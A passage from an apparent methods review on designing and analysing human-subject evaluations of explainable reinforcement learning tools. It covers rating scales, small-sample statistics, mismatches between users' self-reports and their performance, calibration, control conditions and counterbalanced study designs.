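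On a 7-point item, researchers reverse a score by subtracting it from 8. On a four-item scale, someone who marks 6 on every statement would average 6 if all the items were positive, 5 if one were reversed, and 4 if two were. Reversed items therefore counteract the tendency to agree, but a negative statement is seldom the exact opposite of a positive one, and people can misread it. Hoffman and colleagues dropped the only reverse-scored item in their draft, about irrelevant details, because many of the experts found it confusing. Schrum and colleagues consider the evidence too divided to recommend for or against balancing a scale. Questions that name both directions are probably better where they fit. Otherwise, reversed items should avoid the word "not", and a pilot should check that people answer them consistently with the rest.

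Some qualities, such as complexity, are best at a moderate level. In *Predicting Satisfaction of Counterfactual Explanations from Human Ratings of Explanatory Qualities* (2025), participants rated complexity from −2 for too simple to +2 for too complex, and the most satisfying explanations clustered near 0. If participants only rate whether an explanation has "sufficient" detail, researchers can't tell when it has too much.

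Schrum and colleagues recommend five to nine response options. Labelling every point helps participants agree on what a 5 means. Schrum and colleagues also suggest that researchers may want to leave out the neutral midpoint once participants have used a robot, since participants should have formed an opinion by then. It may be better, though, to keep the midpoint and add a separate "can't judge" option, so that participants who saw no failures don't have to choose the midpoint.

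### What ordered answers can show

Ratings have an order, but the steps may not be equal. Moving from "agree" to "strongly agree" could take a much larger change of opinion than moving from "neutral" to "slightly agree". The median and the interquartile range depend mainly on the order, but both can leave out a lot of detail. If seven people all give a 5 and three later switch to 7, the median remains 5. With small groups, it is best to publish every rating.

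An average rating depends on the size of the steps between response options. Suppose four people all rate tool A 5, while two rate tool B 2 and two rate it 7 ("strongly agree"). A has the higher average, 5 to 4.5. But if "strongly agree" is so far above "agree" that it should count as 9, B has the higher average, 5.5 to 5. We can't tell from the responses which numbering is right.

*Analyzing Ordinal Data with Metric Models* (Liddell and Kruschke, 2018) shows that treating ordered ratings as equally spaced can produce false differences, miss real ones or reverse their direction, and that averaging several items does not solve the problem. Schrum and colleagues take the more usual view that a summed scale approximates equal steps well enough for t-tests and similar methods, if the data meet the tests' other assumptions.

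Researchers should sum or average items only if the items measure the same thing and the reversed ones have been rescored. Even then, Liddell and Kruschke's warning is serious when ratings cluster at one end of the scale, because a participant who would rate every item above 7 if the scale allowed it is also limited to the maximum total. If ratings cover most of the scale and are about equally spread for both tools, the average is unlikely to mislead much. An ordinal analysis can serve as a check.

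### Seven paired ratings

The invented ratings below match the medians (6 for LangXRL, 5 for the baseline) and interquartile ranges that Wu and colleagues report for the seven developers' answers about limitations. Cases A and B contain the same ratings for each tool and differ only in who gave each one.

| Developer | Baseline | LangXRL, case A | Change | LangXRL, case B | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
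| 1 | 2 | 4 | +2 | 7 | +5 |
| 2 | 3 | 5 | +2 | 7 | +4 |
| 3 | 4 | 5 | +1 | 6 | +2 |
| 4 | 5 | 6 | +1 | 6 | +1 |
| 5 | 6 | 6 | 0 | 5 | −1 |
| 6 | 6 | 7 | +1 | 5 | −1 |
| 7 | 6 | 7 | +1 | 4 | −2 |

The Wilcoxon signed-rank test ranks the changes by size, ignoring their direction, and then adds up the ranks of the increases and of the decreases separately. If the tools were equally good, all $2^7 = 128$ patterns of increases and decreases would be equally likely. The smallest possible two-sided p-value is $2/128$, about 0.016, which occurs when all seven changes go the same way, however large they are. A simple count of how many developers did better with one tool has the same minimum. If only the smallest change goes the other way, and no two changes are equal in size, the p-value is $4/128$, about 0.031.

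In case A, developer 5 gave both tools the same rating. The usual procedure drops such pairs, which leaves six pairs and a p-value of $2/64$, or 0.031. If two developers had each rated the tools equally, the p-value could not have fallen below $2/32$, or 0.063, even if the other five had all preferred the same tool.

In case B, some changes are equal in size, so they share an average rank. The three one-step changes each get rank 2, the two two-step changes each get 4.5, and the largest changes get 6 and 7. The ranks of the decreases add up to 8.5. Of the 128 patterns, 27 give a sum that low or lower, so the two-sided p-value is $54/128$, or 0.42. So the published medians and ranges are compatible both with fairly good evidence for LangXRL and with almost none.

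At most two developers gave LangXRL a 7, while either three gave the baseline at least 6 or two gave it 7. At least one developer therefore did not rate LangXRL higher than the baseline, so the p-value cannot have been below 0.031.

Standard tables for the test assume no ties, and some programs switch to an approximation that is poor for so few people. Researchers should have the computer go through all 128 patterns instead. If all seven changes were one step in size, their ranks would be equal and the test would reduce to that simple count, in which a single change in the opposite direction gives a p-value of 0.125.

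Schrum and colleagues recommend tests of this kind for single items, and cite a simulation in which the t-test gave more false positives than the signed-rank test in samples of 5 to 15. But the signed-rank test also relies on assumptions about distance. It ranks a move from 2 to 4 above a move from 6 to 7, which makes sense only if the steps are roughly comparable. A test that counts only increases and decreases avoids this, but ignores how large they are.

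Ordinal regression estimates the steps from the data. One version, the ordered probit model, sets

$$P(Y_{ij} \le k) = \Phi(\theta_k - \beta T_{ij} - u_i),$$

where $Y_{ij}$ is person $i$'s rating in condition $j$, $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal curve, and $T_{ij}$ is 1 for the new tool and 0 for the baseline. The cut-offs $\theta_k$ separate neighbouring points and need not be evenly spaced. As in the model of fault detection, $u_i$ allows for differences between people, here in how generously they rate, and $\beta$ is the effect of the tool. If an average person would give the baseline at least a 6 half the time, $\beta = 0.5$ would raise that to 69% for the new tool.

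The ordinal regression model can also include the task, the order of the tools and several items at once, which the signed-rank test cannot do. But seven people give only 14 ratings, far too few to estimate six cut-offs, the variation between people and the tool's effect. Such a small study should show the paired ratings and report an exact test. With several dozen participants, ordinal regression is the better choice.

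### Many items and one hypothesis

Each additional test is another chance of a false positive. With seven independent tests at the 5% level, the probability of at least one false positive is $1 - 0.95^7$, or 30%. Schrum and colleagues cite a study that tested more than 200 diagnoses against people's star signs and found that Leos were significantly more likely to be in hospital with gastrointestinal bleeding.

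The Bonferroni correction divides the significance threshold by the number of tests. For the seven statements in the LangXRL study, the threshold would be $0.05/7$, or about 0.007. With seven raters, even a unanimous result gives a p-value of 0.016, which would be significant only if there were three tests or fewer.

A better solution is to name one primary outcome, such as the total score on a scale, before anyone takes part. Researchers can still report results for the separate items, but as ideas to test in later studies.

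Separate items are rarely independent evidence. In *Predicting Satisfaction of Counterfactual Explanations from Human Ratings of Explanatory Qualities*, ratings of feasibility, consistency, completeness, trust and other qualities mostly rose and fell together across 30 scenarios. If a tool scores higher than another on five of seven items, all five results may reflect a single advantage, perhaps that people like it more.

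### Common errors in practice

Only 3 of the 110 papers that Schrum and colleagues reviewed, from a leading human-robot interaction conference between 2016 and 2019, applied proper tests to well-designed scales. Among the others:

- 18% of papers used fewer than four items for a complex attitude
- 56% did not confirm that their data met the assumptions of their tests
- 31% reported means and standard deviations for single items
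- 11% tested several related items without a correction, and about 40% of the results in these papers were no longer significant after one

The standard is strict, and Schrum and colleagues admit that their own earlier work didn't meet it. They also stress that their review does not refute any paper's conclusions. Some of the rules are disputed, including the one on averaging. The uncorrected tests are the most worrying errors because the review shows how correcting them affected the results.

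Human-computer interaction research had already shown similar problems. Communications of the ACM describes a 2010 count by Kaptein, Nass and Markopoulos, in which 45% of the previous year's CHI conference papers reported Likert-type data but only 8% used non-parametric statistics to analyse it.

### A questionnaire tested on 286 people

Silva, Schrum and colleagues (2022), in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, wanted a questionnaire for people without technical training, because experts had judged the items of the Explanation Satisfaction Scale. They wrote 30 items, ten of them negative, about whether explanations are clear, usable and easy to reproduce mentally. Each item is scored from 1 to 7, so totals range from 30 to 210.

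They tried it in an online study that used multiple-choice questions about everyday situations rather than reinforcement learning. A virtual agent suggested an answer to each of 14 main questions and was wrong on five. Participants saw either no explanation or one of seven kinds that the researchers had written by hand.

| Condition | Mean total | Mean per item |
|---|---|---|
| Counterfactual | 177 | 5.9 |
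| No explanation | 158 | 5.3 |
| Probability scores | 145 | 4.8 |

Counterfactuals scored significantly higher than no explanation (p = 0.012), and probability scores did significantly worse than every other kind of explanation. People who had received no explanations in the main task (middle row) still rated "the explanations" at 5.3 out of 7 on average. Perhaps they were rating the agent's suggestions. A score of 5 for a new tool is therefore hard to interpret without a comparison group.

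Silva and colleagues used factor analysis to cut the questionnaire to 14 items in three groups, with alphas of 0.81 to 0.83. They interpret the groups as transparency, usability and simulatability, which is whether people could reproduce the agent's reasoning. But all five items in one group are worded negatively, and all nine in the other two are worded positively. The negative wording may explain part of the grouping, as it may for the split between trust and distrust in Jian and colleagues' scale. Silva and colleagues left validating the short version to later work.

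Scores on the full questionnaire correlated at 0.56 with trust, which participants rated in the same session. Silva and colleagues take this as support for their questionnaire, because the two sets of items don't overlap. However, people who tend to give favourable ratings would score high on both, which could explain part of the correlation.

The correlation between questionnaire scores and the number of questions that participants answered correctly was only 0.15 (p = 0.01), so the questionnaire rankings account for about 2% of the variation in accuracy rankings. The experiment doesn't support the paper's conclusion that explainability "significantly improves performance". Participants were given explanations at random, and accuracy did not differ significantly between the eight conditions, although questionnaire scores did.

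## Do users' own reports match their performance?

Silva and colleagues found a weak link between users' ratings and their accuracy, and other researchers who have compared ratings with performance directly have found similar mismatches. People often prefer, or feel they understand, a tool other than the one that helps them most. How often this happens is less certain, because each study covers only a few tools.

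### Naming an agent's goal

The most direct comparison for reinforcement learning agents is *A Comparative User Evaluation of XRL Explanations using Goal Identification*, from October 2025. Towers, Du and colleagues trained four agents to play Ms. Pacman, rewarding one for eating dots, one for eating energy pills and ghosts, one for surviving, and one for losing a life as fast as possible. The 100 online participants answered four questions with each of four explanation tools. In each question, they saw a game situation with an explanation and chose which of the four goals the agent had. Random guessing would give the right answer 25% of the time.

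After the four questions, participants used a 1-to-5 scale to rate their confidence, how easy it was to identify the goal, and how well the explanation helped them understand it.

| Tool | What participants saw | Correct goal | Confidence | Ease | Understanding |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Similar situation (DSE) | Video of the agent in a similar situation from its training | 53.0% | 3.48 | 3.23 | 3.56 |
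| Reward forecast (TRD) | Text and chart of the rewards expected over the next 40 steps | 34.9% | 2.94 | 2.61 | 3.01 |
| Next action (OAD) | A sentence naming the next action | 28.7% | 3.25 | 3.06 | 3.50 |
| Saliency map (SARFA) | The parts of the picture that most influenced the next action | 22.5% | 2.98 | 2.72 | 3.23 |

The video came first on accuracy and on all three ratings. The reward forecast came second on accuracy but last on every rating. Participants rated the sentence about the next action almost as high as the video for understanding, but their accuracy with it was close to chance.

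Towers and colleagues conclude that self-reports cannot determine whether an explanation is effective. But four tools are too few to establish whether accuracy and ratings correlate across tools. The rank correlation between them is 0.4, and even a perfect match between the two rankings would occur by chance one time in 24.

The low ratings for the reward forecast may also have been fair, since participants who found it hard to use were right about most of the questions. On three of the four goals, participants answered correctly only about 30% of the time. They did better on the goal of losing a life, at 50.5%, but only the agent with that goal had negative rewards, so they could recognise it from a minus sign.

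With the next-action sentence, participants did best on the survival agent (46.5%), but they chose "survive" in 144 of 400 answers, so their preference for that answer explains much of the result. With the saliency map, the most common answer was wrong for all four goals. Towers and colleagues suggest that what people consider important for a given goal differs from what the network relies on.

Within most of the tools, a person's ratings also did not correlate with the number of goals that person identified. This is weak evidence where nearly everyone was guessing, because ratings can't predict whose guesses will be lucky. With the saliency map, 33 of the 100 participants got all four questions wrong, compared with about 32 expected from pure guessing. It is more worrying that these participants still gave the saliency map an average of 3.23 out of 5 for helping them understand the goal.

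Participants also stated their confidence after each answer. The table gives the share of correct answers at each confidence level, with the number of answers in brackets.

| Tool | Very unconfident | Unconfident | Neutral | Confident | Very confident |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Similar situation | 80.0% (5) | 31.2% (32) | 48.9% (92) | 55.9% (213) | 60.3% (58) |
| Reward forecast | 56.2% (16) | 30.6% (72) | 32.6% (132) | 36.9% (149) | 35.5% (31) |
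| Next action | 55.6% (9) | 28.6% (42) | 28.7% (129) | 29.7% (172) | 20.8% (48) |
| Saliency map | 21.4% (14) | 16.9% (83) | 25.2% (115) | 23.8% (143) | 24.4% (45) |

With the video, accuracy rose with confidence, from 31.2% to 60.3%, excluding the five "very unconfident" answers. With the next-action sentence, participants who were very confident were right 20.8% of the time, slightly below chance. Accuracy with this tool was flat across the three middle confidence levels, although Towers and colleagues describe it as falling at every step. Across all four tools, participants were confident or very confident in 859 of 1,600 answers, and 38% of those were correct.

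Towers and colleagues name several limits. Some participants said the task or explanations confused them. Four questions per tool give little data, and the survey had no attention checks after the opening comprehension questions. The agents sometimes played badly for their own goals, which would make those goals harder to recognise. It also matters that three of the four tools come from earlier work by Towers, and the only outside tool, the saliency map, came last. Asking about goals favours tools that show the future, whereas a saliency map explains only the next action.

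### The same policy in four formats

Tools that show different information are hard to compare fairly, so Tambwekar and Gombolay (2024) gave everyone the same information in *Towards reconciling usability and usefulness of policy explanations for sequential decision-making systems*. They presented one policy for a simulated car on a three-lane highway as a decision tree, a paragraph of text, a simplified text with indentation, or a program of if-else statements. Each of the 231 online participants saw one format. Participants watched four eight-second clips and chose the car's next few moves from five options, first without the explanation and then with it.

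Participants given the tree predicted the car's behaviour significantly better than those given the plain text (p < 0.01) or the simplified text (p < 0.001). But participants rated the simplified text significantly more useful than the tree (p < 0.05). Tambwekar and Gombolay call this a trade-off between preference and performance. The trade-off is narrow, because they report no significant difference between the tree and either text in ease of use, intention to use or trust.

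Compared with the tree, the simplified text did significantly better among people with little computer science experience than among those with more. Only 46 participants reported any such experience, so this finding is based on a small group.

Another part of the experiment shows that attitudes can change without understanding changing. Before making any predictions, some participants watched a video in which the car crashed, while others watched it reach a finish line. The same policy drove the car in both videos. Those who saw it succeed had a significantly better attitude towards the agent, but they didn't understand the explanation any better.

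### When the test task misleads too

Performance scores can also mislead if they come from the wrong task. *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading in Evaluating Explainable AI* (Buçinca, Lin and colleagues, 2020) compares a real task with a proxy task, an artificial stand-in. Participants saw photographs of 24 plates of food. In the proxy task, 183 people predicted whether a simulated AI would say that fat made up more than a certain share of the plate. In the real task, 102 people made that judgement themselves, most of them with advice from the AI, which was right 75% of the time.

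Everyone who received explanations saw two kinds. One showed four similar plates, and the other listed the ingredients the AI had recognised.

| | Similar plates | Ingredient list |
|---|---|---|
| **Predicting the AI:** trust, out of 5 | 3.55 | 3.40 |
| Would prefer to use | 62% | 38% |
| Correct predictions | 64% | 64% |
| **Judging the food:** trust, out of 5 | 3.44 | 3.68 |
| Preferred | 37% | 63% |
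| Correct when the AI was right | 78% | 81% |
| Correct when the AI was wrong | 63% | 48% |

People's preference reversed between the tasks. In the real task, they trusted and preferred the ingredient list, but they caught more of the AI's errors with the similar plates (p = 0.01). Each person saw only three errors with each kind of explanation, but Buçinca and colleagues repeated both experiments and got the same main results.

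Mental effort may explain the reversal. People predicting the AI must study the explanation, and they prefer the one that is easier to study. People judging the food can skip the explanation and accept the advice, and they may take a demanding explanation they have barely read as a sign of competence.

This matters for reinforcement learning because predicting an agent's next action, a common objective test, is a proxy task. Naming the agent's goal is also a proxy task, unless the user's job is to identify that goal. A passenger who predicts a car's moves well after studying an explanation might not look at the explanation in traffic. The food study used single decisions and a simulated AI, so how far the reversal applies to reinforcement learning agents is unknown.

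### Why people overrate explanations

People tend to believe they understand how something works until they have to explain it. Rozenblit and Keil (2002) named this the illusion of explanatory depth. *Understanding, fast and shallow* describes how their participants rated their understanding of 48 things, such as a zipper, and then wrote step-by-step explanations of four of them. Participants rated their understanding lower after writing the explanations. The overestimate was larger for mechanisms than for facts, stories or procedures such as cooking pasta.

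Chromik, Eiband and colleagues (2021), in *I Think I Get Your Point, AI!*, found the same drop with explanations of AI. Forty people in moderated sessions and 107 online workers acted as private lenders. They saw 16 loan requests, each with a predicted risk of default and shading that showed how much each fact about the borrower had contributed to the prediction. Participants felt they understood the model less well after the researchers examined their understanding. Chromik and colleagues had expected this partly because people who know which facts a model uses may assume they also know how it combines them. A saliency map could similarly mislead a user who learns from it that a car's policy responds to pedestrians and vans, but not what the policy does when both appear.

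People may also answer an easier question than the one they were asked. *Subjective Understanding is Reduced by Mechanistic Framing* suggests that people confuse knowing how to operate a device with knowing how its parts produce its behaviour. This might explain the high rating for the next-action sentence in the Ms. Pacman study. "The agent will move left" is clear, and participants may have rated how clear the sentence was rather than how well they understood the agent's goal.

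An explanation can raise trust even when it has no content. In *The Impact of Placebic Explanations on Trust in Intelligent Systems*, Eiband, Buschek and colleagues (2019) gave 30 people a mock-up of an app that recommends meals. Ten got no explanations, ten got real ones, and ten got empty ones, such as a request for personal details "because they are necessary for the algorithm".

| | No explanation | Empty | Real |
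|---|---|---|---|
| Agreed that they trust the algorithm and its recommendations | 2 of 10 | 9 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| Agreed that the explanations made the algorithm more understandable | – | 8 of 10 | 9 of 10 |
| Chose the recommended salad | 0 of 10 | 4 of 10 | 4 of 10 |

Participants were choosing meals for an imaginary mother who dislikes salad, so those who picked salad followed the algorithm's advice over her taste. Empty explanations therefore seem to have affected behaviour as well as ratings, although a gap of four people in ten could be chance. The samples are also too small to show that empty explanations work as well as real ones. Eiband and colleagues recommend using empty explanations as a baseline to separate the effect of an explanation's content from the effect of receiving any explanation.

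Poor explanations can also make a system seem worse than it is. *The Effects of Meaningful and Meaningless Explanations on Trust* (Nourani, Kabir and colleagues, 2019) found that people underestimated an image classifier's accuracy when its explanations made little sense to them. The empty sentences in the meal app may have had a different effect because they gave people nothing to disagree with, whereas LangXRL's baseline visibly contradicted the agent.

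Politeness towards the researcher is another reason users' reports can differ from their performance. *"Yours is Better!" Participant Response Bias in HCI* (Dell, Vaidyanathan and colleagues, 2012) describes interviews with 450 men in Bangalore. In the first experiment, 200 of them watched the same video on two identical phones, and the interviewer mentioned that one phone used her new player. Of these men, 103 preferred her phone, 41 preferred the other, and 56 saw no difference. Among rickshaw drivers who spoke to a foreign interviewer through a translator, 35 preferred the interviewer's phone and 7 preferred the other.

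Dell and colleagues then made one video visibly worse. When the interviewer did not link herself to either video, 4 of 50 drivers preferred the worse one. When the foreign interviewer presented it as hers, 27 of 50 did. The effect was smaller among university students, where the number who chose the worse video rose from 1 to 10 of 50. Participants who install a new explanation tool with its developers' help, as LangXRL's did, can easily guess which tool the developers hope they will like.

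A tool can benefit just from being new. In *Quantifying the Novelty Bias when Evaluating Interactive Prototypes* (Ma, Hiniker and Wobbrock, 2026), 48 people compared pairs of mice, keyboards, search engines and chatbots. The two versions in each pair differed only in looks and in a label, "old" or "new". Up to 77% of participants preferred the "new" version. Performance differed less, but people still missed 9.7% fewer targets with the "new" mouse. An objective measure therefore reduces this bias but doesn't remove it.

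Users can also mistake ease of processing, or fluency, for quality. In the food study's proxy task, participants found the similar plates less mentally demanding and trusted them more, yet they predicted the AI equally well with both explanations. *Misconceptions in Physics Explainer Videos and the Illusion of Understanding* warns that learners are especially prone to overestimate their understanding when something is explained to them, as in an online video. Smooth clips of an agent at work could have the same effect. Fluency can't fully explain users' judgments, however, since participants in the food study preferred the more demanding explanation when they did the real task.

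### What self-report is good for

Self-report is the natural measure for questions about the user, such as workload. In the food study's proxy task, the two explanations led to the same accuracy, and only the ratings showed that one took more effort. A developer who uses a tool for eight hours a day would care about that difference.

Willingness to use a tool matters because people outside a laboratory can ignore it. One participant in Tambwekar and Gombolay's study ignored the text even during the experiment and relied on the first video instead. Participants were also asked whether they would choose the explained agent over one without explanations, and they were significantly more willing to do so with the simplified text than with the program. People may not act on their stated intentions, but a tool that nobody wants to use is unlikely to help, even if people perform well when researchers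 make them use it.

Preference alone is still a poor basis for choosing an explanation. Tambwekar and Gombolay cite a study in which an assistant adapted its explanations to each user. People followed bad advice significantly less often when the assistant balanced their preferences against their performance than when it used only their preferences.

Comments and interviews can reveal why a tool failed, which a score cannot. Some of Tambwekar and Gombolay's participants with little programming experience found the program confusing. One said that it made them "second guess" their first choice. Another complained that the simplified text could have combined its separate statements for left and right. A designer can act on either remark. The LangXRL interviews also showed that people had trouble editing observations.

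Questions about particular events are safer than questions about general merit because participants have less reason to give a polite answer. Dell and colleagues describe research in Indonesian health centres, where patients held back criticism from government staff. The researchers there suggested asking about events and behaviour instead of opinions. In a study of an explanation tool, researchers could ask "Which of the car's decisions surprised you, and what did you look at next?" instead of "Was the tool helpful?" They can also check the first answer against the recording.

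Talking during the task may change how people do it. Buçinca and colleagues had 11 people think aloud while they judged the food. Eight preferred the explanations that showed similar plates. Most people in the proxy task had the same preference, but most people who did the real task in silence did not. The 11 were mainly graduate students, which may explain part of the difference. But people have to read an explanation to talk about it, so a study that measures performance should leave the interview until after the task.

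### Checking confidence against accuracy

Researchers can combine self-report with performance by asking participants how confident they are in each answer. A percentage is the best format because "very confident" has no fixed numerical meaning. For a question with four options, the scale runs from 25%, a pure guess, to 100%. A calibration table then groups the answers by stated confidence and compares that confidence with the share of correct answers in each group.

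The table below does this for the next-action sentence in the Ms. Pacman study. Participants answered in words, so the percentages in the second column are assumptions.

| Stated confidence | Assumed meaning | Answers | Correct | Share correct | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Very unconfident | 25% | 9 | 5 | 55.6% | +31 |
| Unconfident | 40% | 42 | 12 | 28.6% | −11 |
| Neutral | 55% | 129 | 37 | 28.7% | −26 |
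| Confident | 75% | 172 | 51 | 29.7% | −45 |
| Very confident | 90% | 48 | 10 | 20.8% | −69 |

If "very confident" meant 90%, about 43 of the 48 answers in the bottom row should have been correct, but only 10 were. With so few answers, the true share of correct answers could plausibly be anywhere from 12% to 34%, and the range is wider still because some answers came from the same person. Even 34% is far below 90%, so these participants were clearly overconfident. The range also includes the tool's overall accuracy of 29%, so the row does not show that the most confident people did worse than everyone else.

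On the same assumptions, average confidence was 66% with the next-action sentence, 37 points above accuracy, and 69% with the video, 16 points above accuracy. Confidence was similar for the two tools, but a developer who acts on confident answers would make far more mistakes with the next-action sentence.

Participants can be well calibrated without having learned anything. For example, someone who guesses on every four-option question and reports 25% confidence each time is perfectly calibrated. Studies should therefore report accuracy or the Brier score next to the calibration table.

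Not every way of combining the two works. Tambwekar and Gombolay turned confidence into a weight $c$ between 0.2 and 1, added it for a correct prediction and subtracted it for a wrong one. For someone with probability $p$ of being right, the expected score is

$$cp - c(1-p) = c(2p-1).$$

Whenever $p$ is above one half, this is largest at $c = 1$, so a person who is 55% sure does best by claiming to be extremely confident. Improvement is measured as the total after the explanation minus the total before it, so it can also reward higher confidence alone. If someone gets three of four predictions right both times, but the explanation raises their confidence from 0.4 to 0.8 on every answer, their total rises from 0.8 to 1.6 even though they predict the car no better than before.

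## How should the session, the comparison and the sample be designed?

Researchers can find out whether a tool's explanations help only by comparing the scores of people who see the explanations with those of similar people who don't, under otherwise equal conditions. They also need enough participants to tell a real difference from luck.

### Why a study needs a no-explanation condition

*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) reports the experiments with 3,800 participants that Rosenfeld cites. People estimated apartment prices with help from a statistical model. Some saw the model's formula, which added $350,000 for each bathroom and $1,000 for each square foot. Others saw a black box that gave only its prediction. Everyone saw the same apartments and predictions, so the groups differed only in how the researchers presented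 the model.

People who saw a short formula were the best at guessing what the model would predict. In the first experiment, they also reported more confidence in its predictions than people who had a black box with more inputs. But when the model overpriced the last apartment in the test, which had one bedroom and three bathrooms, people who could see the formula corrected the price less than people who couldn't (p = 0.003). A second experiment with 750 new participants gave the same result. Without the black-box groups, the researchers might have recommended showing everyone the formula.

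The harm depended on the procedure. In a third experiment, participants estimated every price before seeing the model, and the formula no longer made them worse at correcting its errors. The harm returned in a fourth experiment, but largely disappeared among people who were warned that the apartment was unusual. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspect that the numbers in the formula distracted people from the apartment itself. *On Interpretability and Overreliance*, which controls for people's prior beliefs, also reports that interpretable models can lead people to rely on them too much. Neither paper used a reinforcement learning agent, but a chart of expected rewards could similarly distract a passenger from a cyclist.

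The first two experiments also had a group with no model. On ordinary apartments, this group did worse than people who had a model. On an apartment with one bedroom and two bathrooms, it did better, because the model's high prediction misled everyone who saw it. With only a black-box group for comparison, the experiments could not have shown that the model helped in the first case and hurt in the second.

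Studies of agents have similar comparisons to choose from:

| Comparison | What a difference would show |
|---|---|
| Replay alone, or replay with the explanation | The explanation adds something to watching the agent |
| Replay with an empty explanation, or with a real one | The content of the explanation matters |
| Another tool's explanation in the same interface, or the tested one | One explanation works better than the other |
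| Person alone, or person with the agent | The agent itself helps or does harm |

Few studies can include all four comparison conditions. The replay alone is the one to keep, because without it researchers can find that one tool outperforms another and miss that both leave participants worse off than the replay alone would.

If hardly anyone succeeds in any condition, either the explanations are poor or the task is too hard. To help tell which, researchers could give a small extra group a plain description of the agent's weakness. Rachum and colleagues plan to give a language model such a description in the "cheat oracle" condition of EvalXRL. If people who know that the car ignores cyclists still fail to take over in time, no explanation of that weakness is likely to help them.

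### Making the explanation the only difference

All groups should have the same replay, buttons, layout and instructions. LangXRL's comparison with plain text did not meet this requirement. In place of the explanation, the no-explanation group could see a panel showing something already visible in the replay, such as the car's speed.

The coffee-making study, *Explainable Reinforcement Learning Agents Using World Models*, comes close to this. The two groups' materials and questions differed only in that one group also saw generated pictures next to the stills. Both groups then rated their satisfaction with the "error reports", a name that made sense with or without the generated pictures. One weakness is that the group with generated pictures saw eight pictures and the other group saw four. Showing the other group an uninformative picture next to each still would have removed this difference.

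Keeping the agent's behaviour the same can take some ingenuity. Dodge, Khanna and colleagues (2021), in *After-Action Review for AI (AAR/AI)*, wanted to compare explanations from a model-free agent, which only estimates how good each action is, and a model-based agent, which also predicts what would happen next. Two separate agents would have played differently, so the researchers had all participants assess the same decisions by one model-based agent. They hid most of its predictions from some participants, who saw only what a model-free agent could have shown them.

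People who receive a ten-minute tutorial on a tool also get ten more minutes with the agent, so the no-explanation group should spend that time practising with the replay. The tutorial's examples must not resemble the planted faults. Rachum and colleagues point out that scores in their benchmark will reflect a method's documentation and examples as well as the method itself, so better documentation or examples could raise the score of an unchanged method. A good tutorial could similarly improve a tool's results in a study with people.

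Viewing time is harder to equalise, because reading an explanation takes time. If both groups have 16 minutes, the explanation group has less time for the replay. If both can take as long as they like, the explanation group may do better just by working longer. A fixed total is usually fairer, since a developer's time is limited too and the comparison should count the time spent reading the explanation. Researchers should still record how long each person spent. In the coffee study people had no time limit, but both groups took about equally long, so extra time cannot explain the better diagnoses.

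### One tool or both for each person?

A between-participants design avoids carry-over, but it needs a larger sample because differences in skill between people add noise to the comparison.

Carry-over can appear even within one condition. In a pilot for their third experiment, Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues asked participants to estimate each apartment's price just before seeing the model's prediction. They expected these first estimates to be similar across groups, but people who saw the short formula gave estimates closer to the model's, probably because they had learned the formula from earlier apartments. The researchers then changed the design to collect all the first estimates before showing participants the model.

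An explanation of an agent can have the same lasting effect. Once a tool has shown someone that the car ignores cyclists, that person will still know it in the next condition. Studies of what people know about an agent's limitations, or how far they trust it, should therefore normally give each person only one tool. If each person uses both tools, the study needs a different agent, with different weaknesses, for each tool.

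Fault detection suits a within-participants design better, provided that the faults differ between the two tasks. Researchers can pilot a pool of faults, pair those with similar hit rates, and randomly assign one of each pair to set A and the other to set B. The sets will still differ a little in difficulty, so each tool should appear equally often with each set and in each position. This is counterbalancing. For two tools and two sets it takes four groups:

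| Group | First task | Second task |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | New tool, faults A | Baseline, faults B |
| 2 | New tool, faults B | Baseline, faults A |
| 3 | Baseline, faults A | New tool, faults B |
| 4 | Baseline, faults B | New tool, faults A |

If the groups are equal in size, this plan cancels the average effects of practice, fatigue and the difference between the fault sets. It doesn't cancel an effect that one tool has on work with the other but not the reverse. Suppose that practice raises everyone's second hit rate by $p$ and that the new tool's true advantage is $\tau$. Suppose also that people who start with the new tool learn a way of searching that raises their later baseline score by a further $k$. The average difference between the tools is then

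$$\left(\tau + \tfrac{p}{2}\right) - \tfrac{p+k}{2} = \tau - \tfrac{k}{2}.$$

Practice cancels out, but half of $k$ remains. As an invented example, suppose the baseline hit rate is 50% in the first task, $\tau$ is 20 points, and $p$ and $k$ are 10 points each. The new tool would score 70% when it comes first and 80% when it comes second, or 75% on average. The baseline would score 50% and 70%, or 60% on average. The measured advantage would be 15 points, although the true advantage is 20.

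The first task alone gives an estimate without this bias, since nobody has used the other tool yet. That estimate is less precise because it compares different people. Researchers should report it next to the main result and add a warning to the main result if the two differ a lot. In a small study, a non-significant difference between the two is only weak evidence that the main result is unbiased.

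With four tools there are 24 possible orders. *A Comparative User Evaluation of XRL Explanations using Goal Identification* drew the order at random for each of its 100 participants, which balances the positions only on average. The four orders ABDC, BCAD, CDBA and DACB would balance them exactly, because each tool appears once in every position. Each tool also immediately follows each of the others once. The study could have given each order to 25 participants.

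Researchers should also assign people to groups in blocks, because assigning 14 people by coin toss produces two groups of seven only 21% of the time. For the four-group plan, they could randomly assign one person from each block of four to each group.

### A one-hour session

This timetable is for a study in which each person uses one tool to examine a driving agent.

| Minutes | Activity |
|---|---|
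| 0–4 | Consent and questions about the participant's background |
| 4–10 | Practice at marking faults in a replay, without the tool |
| 10–18 | Training with the tool, or more replay practice for the no-explanation group |
| 18–20 | Comprehension check |
| 20–36 | Fault task: 40 clips, 10 of them with faults |
| 36–38 | Break |
| 38–46 | Prediction task: 16 new situations, without the tool |
| 46–50 | Ratings |
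| 50–57 | Interview |
| 57–60 | Debriefing and payment |

Each clip lasts 12 seconds and participants have another 12 seconds to answer, so each prediction takes 24 seconds and 40 clips take 16 minutes.

Participants practise the task before using the tool so that they don't have to learn both at once. The comprehension check comes before any scored task because researchers can't judge the explanation from the low score of someone who misread the instructions. It should cover the task and the display, such as what a colour on a saliency map means, but not the agent's faults. People who answer wrongly can repeat the relevant part of the tutorial.

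Participants do the prediction task after the fault task because the prediction task tests what they have learned about the agent. They rate the tool only after both tasks, since rating questions about when the car fails could prompt them to look for failures during the tasks. The interview follows the ratings because discussing the tool's shortcomings first could change how participants rate it.

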